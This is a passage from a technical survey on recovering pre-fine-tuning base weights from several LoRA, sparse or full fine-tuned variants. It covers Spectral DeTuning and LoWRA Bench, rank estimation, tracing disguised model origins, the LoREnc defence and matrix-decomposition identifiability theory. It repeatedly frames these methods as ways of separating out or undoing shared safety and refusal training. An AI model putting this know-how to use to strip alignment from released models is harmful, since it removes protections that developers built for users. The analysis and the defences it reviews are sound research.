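Separate training runs can also produce similar weight changes without inheriting them from an earlier run. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) gives distances between ten fine-tuned versions of a small decision model, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences over all weights. One version is 6.34 from the released weights. If the others had moved equally far in unrelated directions, the versions would be about 9.0 apart. They are actually 6.5 to 7.8 apart, which suggests that their updates share a substantial part. That version and two others are 6.6 to 6.7 apart. Averaging even an unlimited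 number of versions spaced like these three would give weights still about 4.3 from the released ones, or two-thirds of the first version's distance.

This kind of resemblance harms a rank-based calculation less than it harms an average. The ambiguity arises only if some $S$ fits inside the rank limit of every update, and two LoRA updates can point in broadly similar directions without sharing any direction exactly.

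### The first test on real models

Horwitz and colleagues published the first test in February 2024 and revised it that July. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, looks for the base and updates that together come closest to reproducing the variants:

$$\min_{W,\,M_1,\dots,M_n}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|W_i-(W+M_i)\big\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \text{rank}\,M_i\le r$$

The program starts from the average of the variants, then alternates between improving its estimates of the updates and its estimate of the base. It works on each weight matrix separately and needs no training data or model outputs.

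LoWRA Bench, the benchmark built to measure the results, uses three public models whose original weights are available to check against: the image classifier ViT, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the language model Mistral-7B. The classifier and the image generator have 15 LoRA variants each. Mistral has 15 variants trained by SFT, each of which was then trained further with DPO. Outside users fine-tuned the Stable Diffusion variants and shared them on a public marketplace. In total, the benchmark covers 544 weight matrices from the original models and over 8,000 fine-tuned ones.

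Their error measure is the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error per weight, averaged over the matrices. A value of −16 means a typical error of about $10^{-8}$ per weight.

| Model | Variants used | Error of a single variant | Error of the average | Error of Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
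| Mistral-7B, DPO | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

Averaging the weights barely helped, while the low-rank calculation reduced the squared error by a further factor of between roughly 16 million (Mistral SFT) and 200 billion (Mistral DPO). The recovered models also behaved like the originals. Images from the recovered Stable Diffusion scored 0.009 when compared with images from the original, on a scale where 0 means two images look identical. Images from the averaged weights scored 0.482.

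The averages also suggest that the SFT updates share a common part. If the updates were unrelated, averaging $n$ of them would divide the squared error by $n$. The squared error fell by a factor of about 7 for the eight DPO variants, close to the expected 8, but by a factor of only about 4 for the twelve SFT variants. A common part making up roughly a sixth of each SFT update's squared size would account for this, though the estimate is rough because the error measure averages logarithms. The SFT updates might resemble each other because each variant trained on a random 80% of the same dataset. However, the DPO variants' training data overlapped in the same way, and their updates show little sign of a common part.

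It's less clear whether the DPO experiment undid both SFT and DPO or only DPO. Horwitz and colleagues say that each DPO run continued from its own SFT model, so the last weights the runs shared would be Mistral's base model. But the DPO variants are closer to the reference weights than the SFT variants are, which is odd if they contain the changes from both stages. If all the runs had started from a single SFT model, the calculation would have recovered that model instead.

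These variants were also made for the experiment. In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues knew of no foundation model whose developer had aligned several versions with LoRA. The experiment confirmed that the mathematics holds for a real language model at ordinary numerical precision, but it did not recover a base model that anyone was withholding.

### Why practice needed more than three

A program may fail to find the solution even when only one exists. The objective above is not convex, so a method that improves its estimate step by step can stall far from the solution.

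Two of the experiments suggest this was the main difficulty. In the Stable Diffusion test, Horwitz and colleagues ran their program with and without a schedule that fits the strongest directions of each update before the weaker ones. Over 95% of the matrices reached an error of −16 or better with the schedule, compared with fewer than 40% without it. Both versions had the same information because they used the same variants.

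They also varied the rank of the ViT updates in two sets of runs. The errors were −15.6 and −15.8 at rank 8, but −4.8 and −9.6 at rank 32. ViT's attention matrices are 768 wide, and five rank-32 updates span at most 160 directions, so the updates could easily have been independent. Still, the worse rank-32 error, −4.8, is about as large as that of an untreated variant at rank 16.

Numerical precision probably matters as well. When updates nearly share a direction, the base is still unique, but some wrong bases fit almost perfectly, and rounding can hide the difference. Using more variants makes this overlap less likely. The number of variants needed also depends on the goal. The Mistral DPO test had the lowest weight error of the four, but the recovered model's text matched the original's only with eight variants. Horwitz and colleagues expected later methods to need fewer variants by adding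 constraints.

### Unknown ranks and disguised origins

The first version of the paper assumed that all the variants had the same rank and that the observer knew it. The revision dropped this assumption by using differences between variants, in which the base cancels:

$$\text{rank}(W_i-W_j)=\text{rank}(M_i-M_j)\le r_i+r_j$$

By Marsaglia's inequality, the rank of the difference between two variants equals the sum of their updates' ranks if the updates have no directions in common. Suppose the three differences between three variants have ranks 40, 72 and 96. The updates must then have ranks 8, 32 and 64, the only numbers with those pairwise sums. For larger collections, a linear program finds the smallest ranks compatible with all the differences. It found the correct ranks in all of several hundred combinations. With six Stable Diffusion variants of ranks from 8 to 100, the recovery error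 rose to −14.5, still far below the −7.0 of the average.

The differences also reveal when a variant comes from a different base model. When Horwitz and colleagues added a variant of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set descended from version 1.5, the difference between its weights and those of every other variant had full rank.

Safety training shared by all the variants makes the rank estimate too low. If every update is the sum of the same $S$ of rank 8 and an individual part of rank 8, then $S$ cancels in every difference. The differences have rank 16, so the linear program assigns each update a rank of 8 instead of the true 16. A recovery with that limit fits perfectly but returns $W+S$, the common ancestor. In their tests, Horwitz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between the logarithm of the remaining misfit and the error in the weights, of which an observer can calculate only the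 misfit. A small misfit is good evidence that the method has found a common ancestor, but it doesn't show how much training that ancestor had already had.

All of this assumes that the variants store their weights in the same arrangement. Someone can reorder or rescale a network's internal coordinates without changing its output. The difference between two related matrices then typically has a high rank, which hides their relationship. *Origin Tracer* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a model disguised this way is a LoRA variant of a candidate base.

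The test relies on a quantity that the disguise does not change. When the input is a single token, there are no other tokens to attend to, so the attention mechanism's contribution is the normalised input multiplied by the value matrix $W_V$ and then the output matrix $W_O$. Comparing the two models on many such inputs shows how the product $W_VW_O$ has changed, and the rank of this change gives the rank of the LoRA update. Because the disguise also affects the feed-forward block that follows, Liang and colleagues reconstruct the attention output by searching for the vector that the candidate base's feed-forward block would turn into the observed result. They then estimate the rank from the sharpest drop between consecutive singular values. They present a theorem that inputs and outputs determine $W_V$ and $W_O$ uniquely, but the proof establishes only that the product is unique, which is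 sufficient for the test.

On 31 open models the estimates were close. Updates of rank 8 came out as 8 when only the value matrix had changed, updates of rank 128 as 128 to 133, and one of rank 512 as 517. If fine-tuning had changed the output matrix as well, the estimate was about twice the LoRA rank. The algebra explains the doubling:

$$(W_V+M_V)(W_O+M_O)-W_VW_O=M_VW_O+(W_V+M_V)M_O$$

Each term on the right has rank at most $r$, so the sum can have rank $2r$.

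Liang and colleagues applied the test to Reflection-70B, which the company HyperWrite had presented as a fine-tuned Llama 3.1. They traced it to the instruction-following version of Llama 3, which had already had safety training. The test can therefore help identify the ancestor of a set of variants, but it cannot produce a base that the observer doesn't have. It also requires a low-rank change to the value or output matrix and an otherwise unchanged feed-forward block.

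Another approach is to undo the rearrangement directly. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes how to align a suspect model with a known base by estimating a rotation from the two models' token vectors and matching attention heads using products that the disguise does not change. An observer without the base might align variants with each other instead, but the alignment would have to be very accurate. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, the measured update is 0.4% as large as the released weights, so an alignment error of 0.5% would be larger than the update.

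### A defence that uses the same limit

In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against their method, but suggested that developers might modify training so that recovery would need an impractical number of variants. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a different defence, for models that run on users' own devices. It removes the few largest components of the singular value decomposition of each base matrix $W$, which sum to a low-rank matrix $L$, and installs only $W-L$ on the device. Each adapter makes up for the missing part, and a secure area of the hardware holds the keys to the adapters. Stable Diffusion produced unrecognisable images without the keys and worked as before with them.

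When Ahn and colleagues ran Spectral DeTuning on the protected Stable Diffusion, the error stayed high however many adapters they gave it. This is expected algebraically, because the weights on the device lack the same $L$ each time, so more adapters add no equations that could determine it. Removing the largest pieces also maximizes the error for a given number of pieces removed.

Ahn and colleagues present this as practical resistance to such methods, not as a cryptographic guarantee. Retraining the damaged model on 100,000 examples also restored much of its ability to match images to captions, raising its score from 0.118 to 0.231, compared with 0.267 for the original. The scheme works only if part of the model stays secret, so a developer who publishes complete weights cannot use it.

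## Sparsity: separating changes that touch few weights

A full-rank update may still leave most weights almost unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights in the public models they compared changed by no more than 0.00001 during reinforcement learning. Someone who has such an update may be able to split it into a sparse part and a low-rank part. Someone who has several variants but no base model may be able to recover most of the base weights directly from the variants. Both methods depend on which weights change as well as how many.

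### Two ways the split can fail

Suppose a developer trains a model with reinforcement learning that changes few weights, then teaches it refusals with LoRA. The combined update is $C=A+B$, where the reinforcement learning update $A$ is sparse and the LoRA update $B$ has low rank ($A$ and $B$ here are not LoRA's factors). The observer sees $C$ but doesn't know which entries of $A$ are non-zero or the rank of $B$.

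Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe two cases in which nobody could recover the parts. In one, the low-rank part is itself sparse. If $B$ has a single 1 in the top left corner, it could equally well belong to $A$. In the other, the sparse part is packed into one column:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&0\\-1&0&0\\-1&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

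The matrix on the left already has rank 1, so an observer would have no reason to think it contained a sparse part.

The directions of $B$ must be spread over many coordinates, a property called incoherence, to rule out the first case. The non-zero entries of $A$ must be spread over many rows and columns to rule out the second.

### Tangent spaces and the uncertainty principle

Two sets of matrices make these requirements precise. The set $\Omega(A)$ contains every matrix that is zero wherever $A$ is zero, so adding one of them to $A$ creates no non-zero entries in new places. The set $T(B)$ contains the directions in which $B$ can move slightly without its rank rising, to a first approximation. If $B=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition, then

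$$T(B)=\{UX^{\top}+YV^{\top}\}$$

for all matrices $X$ and $Y$ of the right size. Each member is the sum of a matrix whose columns lie in the column space of $B$ and a matrix whose rows lie in its row space. These sets are the tangent spaces of $A$ and $B$. For an observer who somehow knew both, the split would be unique if and only if they had nothing in common except the zero matrix:

$$\Omega(A)\cap T(B)=\{0\}$$

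This condition is called transversality. When $B$ is the three-by-three matrix of ones, $T(B)$ contains the matrices whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $y_i+x_j$, for any numbers $y_1,y_2,y_3$ and $x_1,x_2,x_3$. One of these matrices is non-zero only in the first column, which explains the failure above. But if a matrix in $T(B)$ is zero everywhere off the diagonal, its diagonal must be zero too, so a sparse part confined to the diagonal would be separable from this $B$.

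Chandrasekaran and colleagues use two numbers to test for transversality:

$$\mu(A)=\max_{N\in\Omega(A),\ \|N\|_\infty\le1}\|N\|\qquad\qquad \xi(B)=\max_{N\in T(B),\ \|N\|\le1}\|N\|_\infty$$

Here $\|N\|$ is the largest singular value of $N$, and $\|N\|_\infty$ is its largest entry in absolute value. The number $\mu(A)$ is small when the non-zero entries of $A$ are well spread, and $\xi(B)$ is small when the directions of $B$ are well spread.

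If $\mu(A)\,\xi(B)<1$, the tangent spaces are transverse. Suppose some non-zero $N$ lay in both, and scale it so that its largest singular value is 1. Because $N$ is in $T(B)$, its entries are at most $\xi(B)$ in absolute value. Because it is also in $\Omega(A)$, its largest singular value is at most $\mu(A)\,\xi(B)$, which is less than 1, contradicting the scaling.

Any non-zero matrix $M$ belongs to both of its own tangent spaces, so $\mu(M)\,\xi(M)\ge1$. This uncertainty principle means that no matrix can have both well-spread non-zero entries and well-spread directions.

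Finding the parts takes a slightly stronger condition. Chandrasekaran and colleagues solve

$$\min_{A,B}\ \gamma\|A\|_1+\|B\|_*\qquad\text{subject to}\quad A+B=C$$

where $\|A\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and $\|B\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. These sums stand in for the number of non-zero entries and the rank, which are much harder to minimise. If $\mu(A)\,\xi(B)<1/6$, the true parts are the only solution for a range of values of $\gamma$. The condition doesn't involve the sizes of the changes, so large sparse changes do not hide a small low-rank part.

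An observer wouldn't know the right range for $\gamma$, because it depends on the hidden parts. A solution that stays stable as $\gamma$ varies isn't necessarily correct. In a test on a 25 by 25 matrix with 25 sparse changes and a low-rank part of rank 2, the solution was stable in three ranges of $\gamma$. The program recovered the true parts in the middle range, but put everything into one part in the other two.

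### The guarantee at the size of a real matrix

Calculating $\mu$ and $\xi$ requires knowing the parts, but simpler quantities bound them. The number $\mu(A)$ is at most the largest number of non-zero entries in any row or column of $A$, written $\deg(A)$. For $\xi(B)$, take a vector of length 1 along each coordinate axis and project it onto the row space and the column space of $B$. The longest of these projections is the incoherence, $\text{inc}(B)$, and $\xi(B)$ is at most twice as large. (A low value of this number means high incoherence in the ordinary sense.) The program therefore works whenever

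$$\deg(A)\cdot\text{inc}(B)<\frac{1}{12}$$

For a low-rank part of rank $k$ in an $n$ by $n$ matrix, $\text{inc}(B)$ is at least $\sqrt{k/n}$. At width 4,096 and rank 16, this is $4/64=0.0625$. Two non-zero entries in one row would give a product of at least 0.125, above the limit of 0.083. The guarantee therefore covers at most one non-zero entry in each row and column, or 4,096 of 16.8 million entries (0.024%). Reinforcement learning changes a far larger share of the weights.

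Even this requires the directions to be spread unusually evenly across the coordinates. If the 16 directions are random, about 3% of the coordinate axes have projections longer than 0.083, so the guarantee almost certainly doesn't apply. From rank 29 upwards, it covers no sparse part. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. In the 25 by 25 test, the incoherence was at least 0.28, so the guarantee didn't apply, but the program still found the parts.

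### Changes in random places

Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, proved a much more generous result by assuming that the sparse changes fall in random places. They call the program principal component pursuit. It is the same minimisation with the weighting fixed in advance:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \|B\|_*+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\|A\|_1\qquad\text{subject to}\quad A+B=C$$

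Let $B$ be an $n$ by $n$ matrix of rank $r$ with singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and let $e_i$ be the unit vector along axis $i$. The theorem assumes that, for some number $\nu$,

$$\max_i\|U^{\top}e_i\|^2\le\frac{\nu r}{n}\qquad \max_i\|V^{\top}e_i\|^2\le\frac{\nu r}{n}\qquad \|UV^{\top}\|_\infty\le\frac{\sqrt{\nu r}}{n}$$

It also assumes that the positions of the $m$ non-zero entries of $A$ are uniformly random among all sets of $m$ positions. Then there are positive constants $c$, $\rho_r$ and $\rho_s$ such that, with probability at least $1-cn^{-10}$, the program returns $A$ and $B$ exactly, provided that

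$$r\le\frac{\rho_r\,n}{\nu(\log n)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad m\le\rho_s\,n^2$$

The second condition allows a constant fraction of all entries to change, by any amount and in either direction. Under the earlier guarantee, the permitted fraction shrinks towards zero as the matrix grows.

The theorem doesn't give values for $\rho_r$ and $\rho_s$, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular case, such as rank 16 at width 4,096 with 10% of entries changed, is covered. Experiments are more informative. In one, Candès and colleagues added random changes to 900,000 entries, or 10%, of a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix of rank 150. The program recovered the correct rank and the correct number of changes, with a relative error in the low-rank part of about 2.5 in a million.

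The weights that training changes are not randomly placed, however. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) shows that which weights reinforcement learning changes depends on the pretrained matrix. The changed weights overlapped less than chance would predict with those that matter most to the matrix's largest singular directions. *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference* (2025), which analyzes mathematically when a low-rank part becomes visible against random sparse changes, also notes that real network weights have additional structure. Principal component pursuit may still work on such matrices, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

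Rounding is another difficulty, because real updates are neither exactly sparse nor exactly low-rank. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, consider $C=A+B+Z$, where $Z$ is any noise with $\|Z\|_F\le\delta$. The norm $\|Z\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They relax the constraint to $\|C-A-B\|_F\le\delta$ and prove that, under the same conditions and again with high probability, the estimates $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ satisfy

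$$\sqrt{\|\hat A-A\|_F^2+\|\hat B-B\|_F^2}\;\le\;(8\sqrt5\,n+\sqrt2)\,\delta$$

The theorem's bound on the error is proportional to the noise, and at width 4,096 it is about 73,000 times the noise. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, stores a weight of 0.02 to the nearest 0.00012, so a typical rounding error is about 0.000035. If every weight were about 0.02, the bound would allow a typical error of 2.6 per weight, over a hundred times the weight itself. Actual errors may be far smaller than this worst case, but the theorem alone guarantees almost nothing for published weights.

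### What the method can split

These results apply to an update, so the observer needs both the base model and the trained model. *RoSA* (2024), which proposes a more efficient fine-tuning method, applies this kind of decomposition to the update that full fine-tuning made to one attention matrix of LLaMA2-7B. Full fine-tuning updates were not strictly low-rank, and a low-rank matrix plus a sparse one approximated them better than a low-rank matrix alone.

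The low-rank part would be the safety update only because the developer imagined above used LoRA for refusals and nothing else. If the developer had used the same reinforcement learning to teach both refusals and coding, both would be in the sparse part.

The method can't split a single trained matrix into base and update, since pretrained weights are generally neither sparse nor low-rank. How far they are from this can be measured by rigidity, the number of entries that must change to bring a matrix's rank down to a given level. For a generic $n$ by $n$ matrix and a target rank of $k$, Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the rigidity as $(n-k)^2$. At width 4,096 and rank 16, this is 16.6 million entries, or 99.2% of the matrix. Subtracting a rank-16 matrix from a generic one would therefore leave a remainder with almost no zeros.

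The program would still return two matrices. *Large Language Model Compression with Global Rank and Sparsity Optimization* (2025) uses such a split to save space. It separates each trained weight matrix into a low-rank part for global structure and a sparse part for local detail, neither of which is the base model, and then cuts both down.

### Reading the base off several variants

A missing base is much easier to find when the variants' updates are sparse. Write $W_i=W+M_i$ as before, but now let each $M_i$ be sparse and of any rank. If two variants leave an entry unchanged, both have the base value there. If two separate training runs both change an entry, they will usually change it by different amounts. So when two variants agree on an entry, an observer can take the shared value as the base value.

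An entry stays unresolved if fewer than two variants leave it unchanged. Suppose each of $n$ variants changes each entry with probability $p$, independently of the others. The unresolved fraction is then

$$p^n+n(1-p)p^{n-1}$$

The first term is the chance that every variant changes the entry, and the second is the chance that exactly one leaves it unchanged. With $p=0.2$ and five variants, the sum is $0.00032+0.0064=0.0067$, or 0.67%.

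| Variants | Unresolved if each changes 20% of entries | Unresolved if each changes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 99% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 91.9% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 73.6% |

If each variant changes 20% of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, five variants leave about 113,000 entries unresolved, and ten leave about 70. Even at an unresolved entry, one of the variants usually has the base value. With five variants, this is true about 95% of the time. The right-hand column is closer to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which changes most weights. When 90% of entries change, an observer would need 64 variants to leave less than 1% unresolved.

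In *Distributed Compressive Sensing* (2009), Baron, Duarte and colleagues studied the same structure in networks of sensors. In one of their models, each sensor's signal is the sum of a common signal, which need not be sparse, and a sparse part of its own. Their problem is harder in one respect, because each sensor sends only a few weighted sums of its readings, while an observer with downloaded weights has every entry.

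Rounding makes false agreement more likely. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), bfloat16 rounds away updates smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A change that survives may be only one rounding step up or down, so two variants that both changed an entry could easily agree on the wrong value. Suppose every change is a single step, with up and down equally likely. An observer with five variants could take the median of the five values, which is wrong only if at least three variants moved the same way. If each variant changes 20% of entries, this happens for 1.7% of entries, and the observer can't tell which ones.

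### When the changes fall on the same weights

The calculation depends heavily on independence. If every variant changes the same 20% of entries, those entries stay unresolved however many variants there are.

Real runs fall in between. Mukherjee and colleagues trained one SFT model twice with DPO, varying only the random seed. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. If the positions had been independent, the second run would have changed about 36.7% of the weights that the first run changed. It changed 60.5% of them. The overlap also exceeded chance when they changed the data and the training algorithm.

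With only two variants, this overlap helps the observer because it leaves 49% of entries that neither run touched, compared with 40% under independence. With more variants, it can do a lot of harm. For example, the measured overlap would arise if 18% of weights changed in every run and each of the others had a 23% chance of changing in any given run. Ten variants would then leave 18% of entries unresolved, compared with 0.08% under independence. Two runs aren't enough to show whether the true pattern is this bad.

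Rounding probably causes some of the overlap. A large weight needs a larger update than a small one before its stored value changes. Each weight starts at the same size in every variant, so small weights are more likely to change in all of them.

Training can change the same weight by different amounts in different models. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compares the updates of pairs of models trained with reinforcement learning and finds that, unlike SFT updates, they do not converge on shared principal directions. This would help an observer somewhat, because a weight that differs between two variants must have changed.

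Inherited changes leave no differences, so here too they end up in the estimated base. Candès and colleagues had the same problem with a surveillance video from an airport. They made each of 200 frames a column of a matrix and used principal component pursuit to separate the fixed background from the people walking through it. One person stayed still throughout the video, and the program put that person in the background.

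### When low-rank and sparse parts trade places

Some collections of variants have a low-rank part and a sparse part that no method can fully separate. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (He, Chen and Feng, 2026) analyses one such collection from federated learning, where several organisations, called clients, train on private data and share only their weights. Each client fine-tunes with LoRA, and the server combining the results may not have the base model. Most clients' updates share a row space. The other clients, which the paper calls contaminated, have updates of some other kind.

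The CLAIR method subtracts the clients' weights in pairs, which cancels the base, and stacks the differences into one tall matrix. Differences between two ordinary clients form a low-rank part. Differences that involve a contaminated client form a sparse part with an unusual pattern, filling whole blocks of rows and leaving the others empty.

Take three clients with weight matrices of one row and two columns. The first two have updates along the direction $(1,1)$, and the third is contaminated. Their pairwise differences might be

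$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\3&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\c&c\\d&d\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3-c&1-c\\1-d&-1-d\end{pmatrix}$$

where the first row compares the two ordinary clients. The equation holds for any $c$ and $d$. The first matrix on the right always has rank 1, and the second is always zero in the first row. Even an observer who knows which client is contaminated can't determine the two parts. Transversality fails here whenever any client is contaminated, because the sparse part can fill entire rows and the tangent space of the low-rank part contains every matrix whose rows lie in the shared row space.

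Some information survives, because the second and third rows each have the component $(1,-1)$ at right angles to $(1,1)$, whatever $c$ and $d$ are. He and colleagues prove that the shared row space is identifiable if the low-rank part is not too concentrated in the contaminated blocks. They also prove that the set of contaminated clients is identifiable if those clients are a minority and each differs from every ordinary client in some direction outside the shared row space. If the contaminated client had trained its refusals away, CLAIR could flag it, but only the part of its deviation outside the shared directions would be uniquely determined.

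The base still can't be recovered. If $A$ now stands for the LoRA factor that the ordinary clients share, any matrix of the form $YA$ can move between the base and their updates without raising the rank of any update. Adding more ordinary clients doesn't help, because their row spaces are not independent.

He and colleagues use what is identifiable to improve each client's own weights. In simulations with 40% of clients contaminated, CLAIR classified every client correctly in most settings with smaller matrices, but with 50 by 50 matrices it missed between a fifth and a quarter of the contaminated ones. They also fine-tuned a small transformer to copy sequences of letters, with nine ordinary clients and one contaminated client. CLAIR identified the contaminated client but helped the others only slightly. When the clients' tasks differed, their average accuracy rose from 77.77% with local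 training alone to 77.90%.

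## Diversity: separating what variants share from what each adds

If a developer publishes the base weights along with several variants, an observer can subtract the base from each variant to get that variant's update. Every update then includes the safety training that all the variants inherited. A calculation without the base would count that training as part of the common ancestor. Statistical methods can divide a collection of matrices like this into a shared part and individual parts if the individual parts differ enough from one another. These methods do not show what the shared part does. It could make the model refuse harmful requests, follow the chat format, or both.

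### The shared-plus-individual model

Lock and colleagues introduced the standard model in 2013 for problems such as comparing several kinds of genetic measurement on the same samples. They called it joint and individual variation explained (JIVE). Yang and Ma (2025), in *Estimating shared subspace with AJIVE*, analyse a version with noise. Without the noise, and with the updates $M_1,\dots,M_N$ as the data, the model is

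$$M_i=UC_i^{\top}+U_iD_i^{\top}$$

The columns of $U$ are directions that all the updates share, and the columns of $U_i$ are directions that belong to variant $i$. The matrices $C_i$ and $D_i$ determine how strongly each input pushes the output in those directions. They can differ between variants, so the shared parts need not be equal. In the following two updates, only the direction of the first coordinate is shared:

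$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The shared part of each update is its first row. The individual part is the second row of $M_1$ and the third row of $M_2$.

Later methods fit the same structure in other settings. Shi and Al Kontar (2022), in *Personalized PCA*, find shared and individual directions in data that stays on separate devices. Shi, Fattahi and Al Kontar (2023), in *Heterogeneous Matrix Factorization*, work with the matrices directly, even if some entries are missing. They also point out that the model as written has an ambiguity. For any matrix $R$ of the right size,

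$$UC_i^{\top}+U_iD_i^{\top}=U\,(C_i+D_iR^{\top})^{\top}+(U_i-UR)\,D_i^{\top}$$

so pieces of the individual part can move into the shared part without changing the sum. All these methods prevent this by requiring the individual directions to be at right angles to the shared ones, $U^{\top}U_i=0$.

The requirement excludes no updates, because some choice of $R$ always satisfies it. But it is a convention, and training does not have to follow it. Suppose the shared direction is $(1,0)$ and one variant's coding practice pushed its output along $(1,1)$. The method splits that push into $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and counts the $(1,0)$ piece as shared. A variant's shared part can therefore include something only that variant learned.

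### Why right angles are not enough

Suppose that the columns of every update span the same plane, and the observer knows that there is one shared direction and one individual direction per variant. Any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane would fit the updates equally well, and either direction in the pair could be the shared one. Shi and Al Kontar use this counterexample to show that when the individual directions are all the same, no calculation can separate them from the shared ones.

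The diversity condition excludes such cases. Let $P_i$ be the projection onto the individual directions of variant $i$, which equals $U_iU_i^{\top}$ if the columns of $U_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The condition is that

$$\lambda_{\max}\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}P_i\right)\le 1-\theta\qquad\text{for some }\theta>0$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, the greatest factor by which the averaged matrix stretches any vector. For a vector $v$ of length 1, $v^{\top}P_iv$ is the squared cosine of the angle between $v$ and the individual directions of variant $i$. The eigenvalue is therefore the highest average squared cosine that any single direction can reach. It equals 1 only if some direction belongs to the individual part of every variant. (The statistics papers call the condition "misalignment", which has nothing to do with AI misalignment.)

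If three variants have one individual direction each, and the three are at right angles, the average is

$$\frac13\left[\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}1/3&0&0\\0&1/3&0\\0&0&1/3\end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue is 1/3, so $\theta$ can be as high as 2/3. If the three directions are identical, the average is the same projection again. Its largest eigenvalue is 1, and the condition fails. Two directions at 60 degrees are in between. Place them 30 degrees to either side of the horizontal axis, and the average is

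$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos^2 30^\circ&0\\0&\sin^2 30^\circ\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue is 0.75, which leaves $\theta=0.25$.

This is a much weaker requirement than the joint independence that an observer needs when the base is missing. Two variants can be enough, and their individual directions may be fairly close. The shared directions are those in the column space of every update, so anything that most but not all variants learned counts as individual. If two of three variants have the same individual direction and the third has a perpendicular one, the largest eigenvalue is 2/3 and the condition holds, but the method will not identify what the two have in common.

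For updates from full fine-tuning, the observer has to keep only the largest components of each update's singular value decomposition. The column space of a full-rank update contains every direction, so without this step every direction would look shared. The choice of cutoff affects which directions count as shared.

Measures of average overlap can't replace the condition. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) compares updates from full fine-tuning on different games by the mean squared cosine of the angles between their leading directions. The result ranges from 0 for perpendicular sets of directions to 1 for identical ones. With 16 directions per update, an overlap of 0.25 could mean that four directions coincide exactly and twelve are perpendicular, or that all sixteen pairs are 60 degrees apart and the two updates have no direction in common.

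When $\theta$ is positive but small, errors in the data matter more. Shi and Al Kontar prove that the squared error in the estimated directions is at most

$$\frac{8}{\theta\delta^2}\times(\text{average squared error in the covariance matrices})$$

where $\delta$ measures how clearly the directions stand out from the noise. Going from three perpendicular directions to two at 60 degrees raises this limit by a factor of 2.7. At $\theta=0.01$, it is 67 times as high as for the three perpendicular directions.

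### Adding sparse changes

Some updates may contain sparse changes as well, for instance from reinforcement learning. Shi, Fattahi and Al Kontar (2024), in *Triple Component Matrix Factorization*, show that an observer can sometimes recover three parts from each update:

$$M_i=UC_i^{\top}+U_iD_i^{\top}+E_i$$

where $E_i$ is sparse. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Rank and incoherence.** The shared part has rank $r_1$ and each individual part has rank $r_2$, with $r=r_1+r_2$. The directions of both parts are incoherent to a degree set by a number $\mu$, which is 1 when they are spread perfectly evenly and higher when they are not.
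- **Diversity.** The individual parts satisfy the diversity condition with some $\theta>0$.
- **Sparsity.** At most a fraction $\alpha$ of the entries in any row or column of $E_i$ are non-zero, and $\alpha$ is at most a constant times $\theta/(\mu^4r^2)$.

Incoherence and sparsity make it possible to separate the low-rank parts from the sparse part $E_i$, and diversity makes it possible to separate the shared low-rank part from the individual one. The algorithm treats the largest entries as sparse changes, splits what remains into shared and individual parts, then repeats with a lower threshold for sparse changes. Its error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a level set by the precision of the calculation.

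The theorem allows sparse changes of any size, and they do not have to be in random places, but it allows very few of them. If both ranks are 16, the directions are perfectly spread ($\mu=1$) and $\theta$ is 2/3, then $\theta/(\mu^4r^2)$ is about 0.00065. In a matrix 4,096 wide, this is 2.7 entries per row, times an unspecified constant. At $\mu=2$, it is 0.17 entries per row, times the same constant. (The discussion of the theorem has $\theta^2$ in place of $\theta$, which would be stricter, but the convergence rate agrees with $\theta$.) In the public models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared, reinforcement learning noticeably changed at least 4% of the weights, which would average about 164 per row in a matrix of this width. Collecting more variants doesn't raise the limit, because it doesn't depend on the number of variants. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the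 algorithm may also work on updates that the theorem does not cover.

### What more variants can and cannot do

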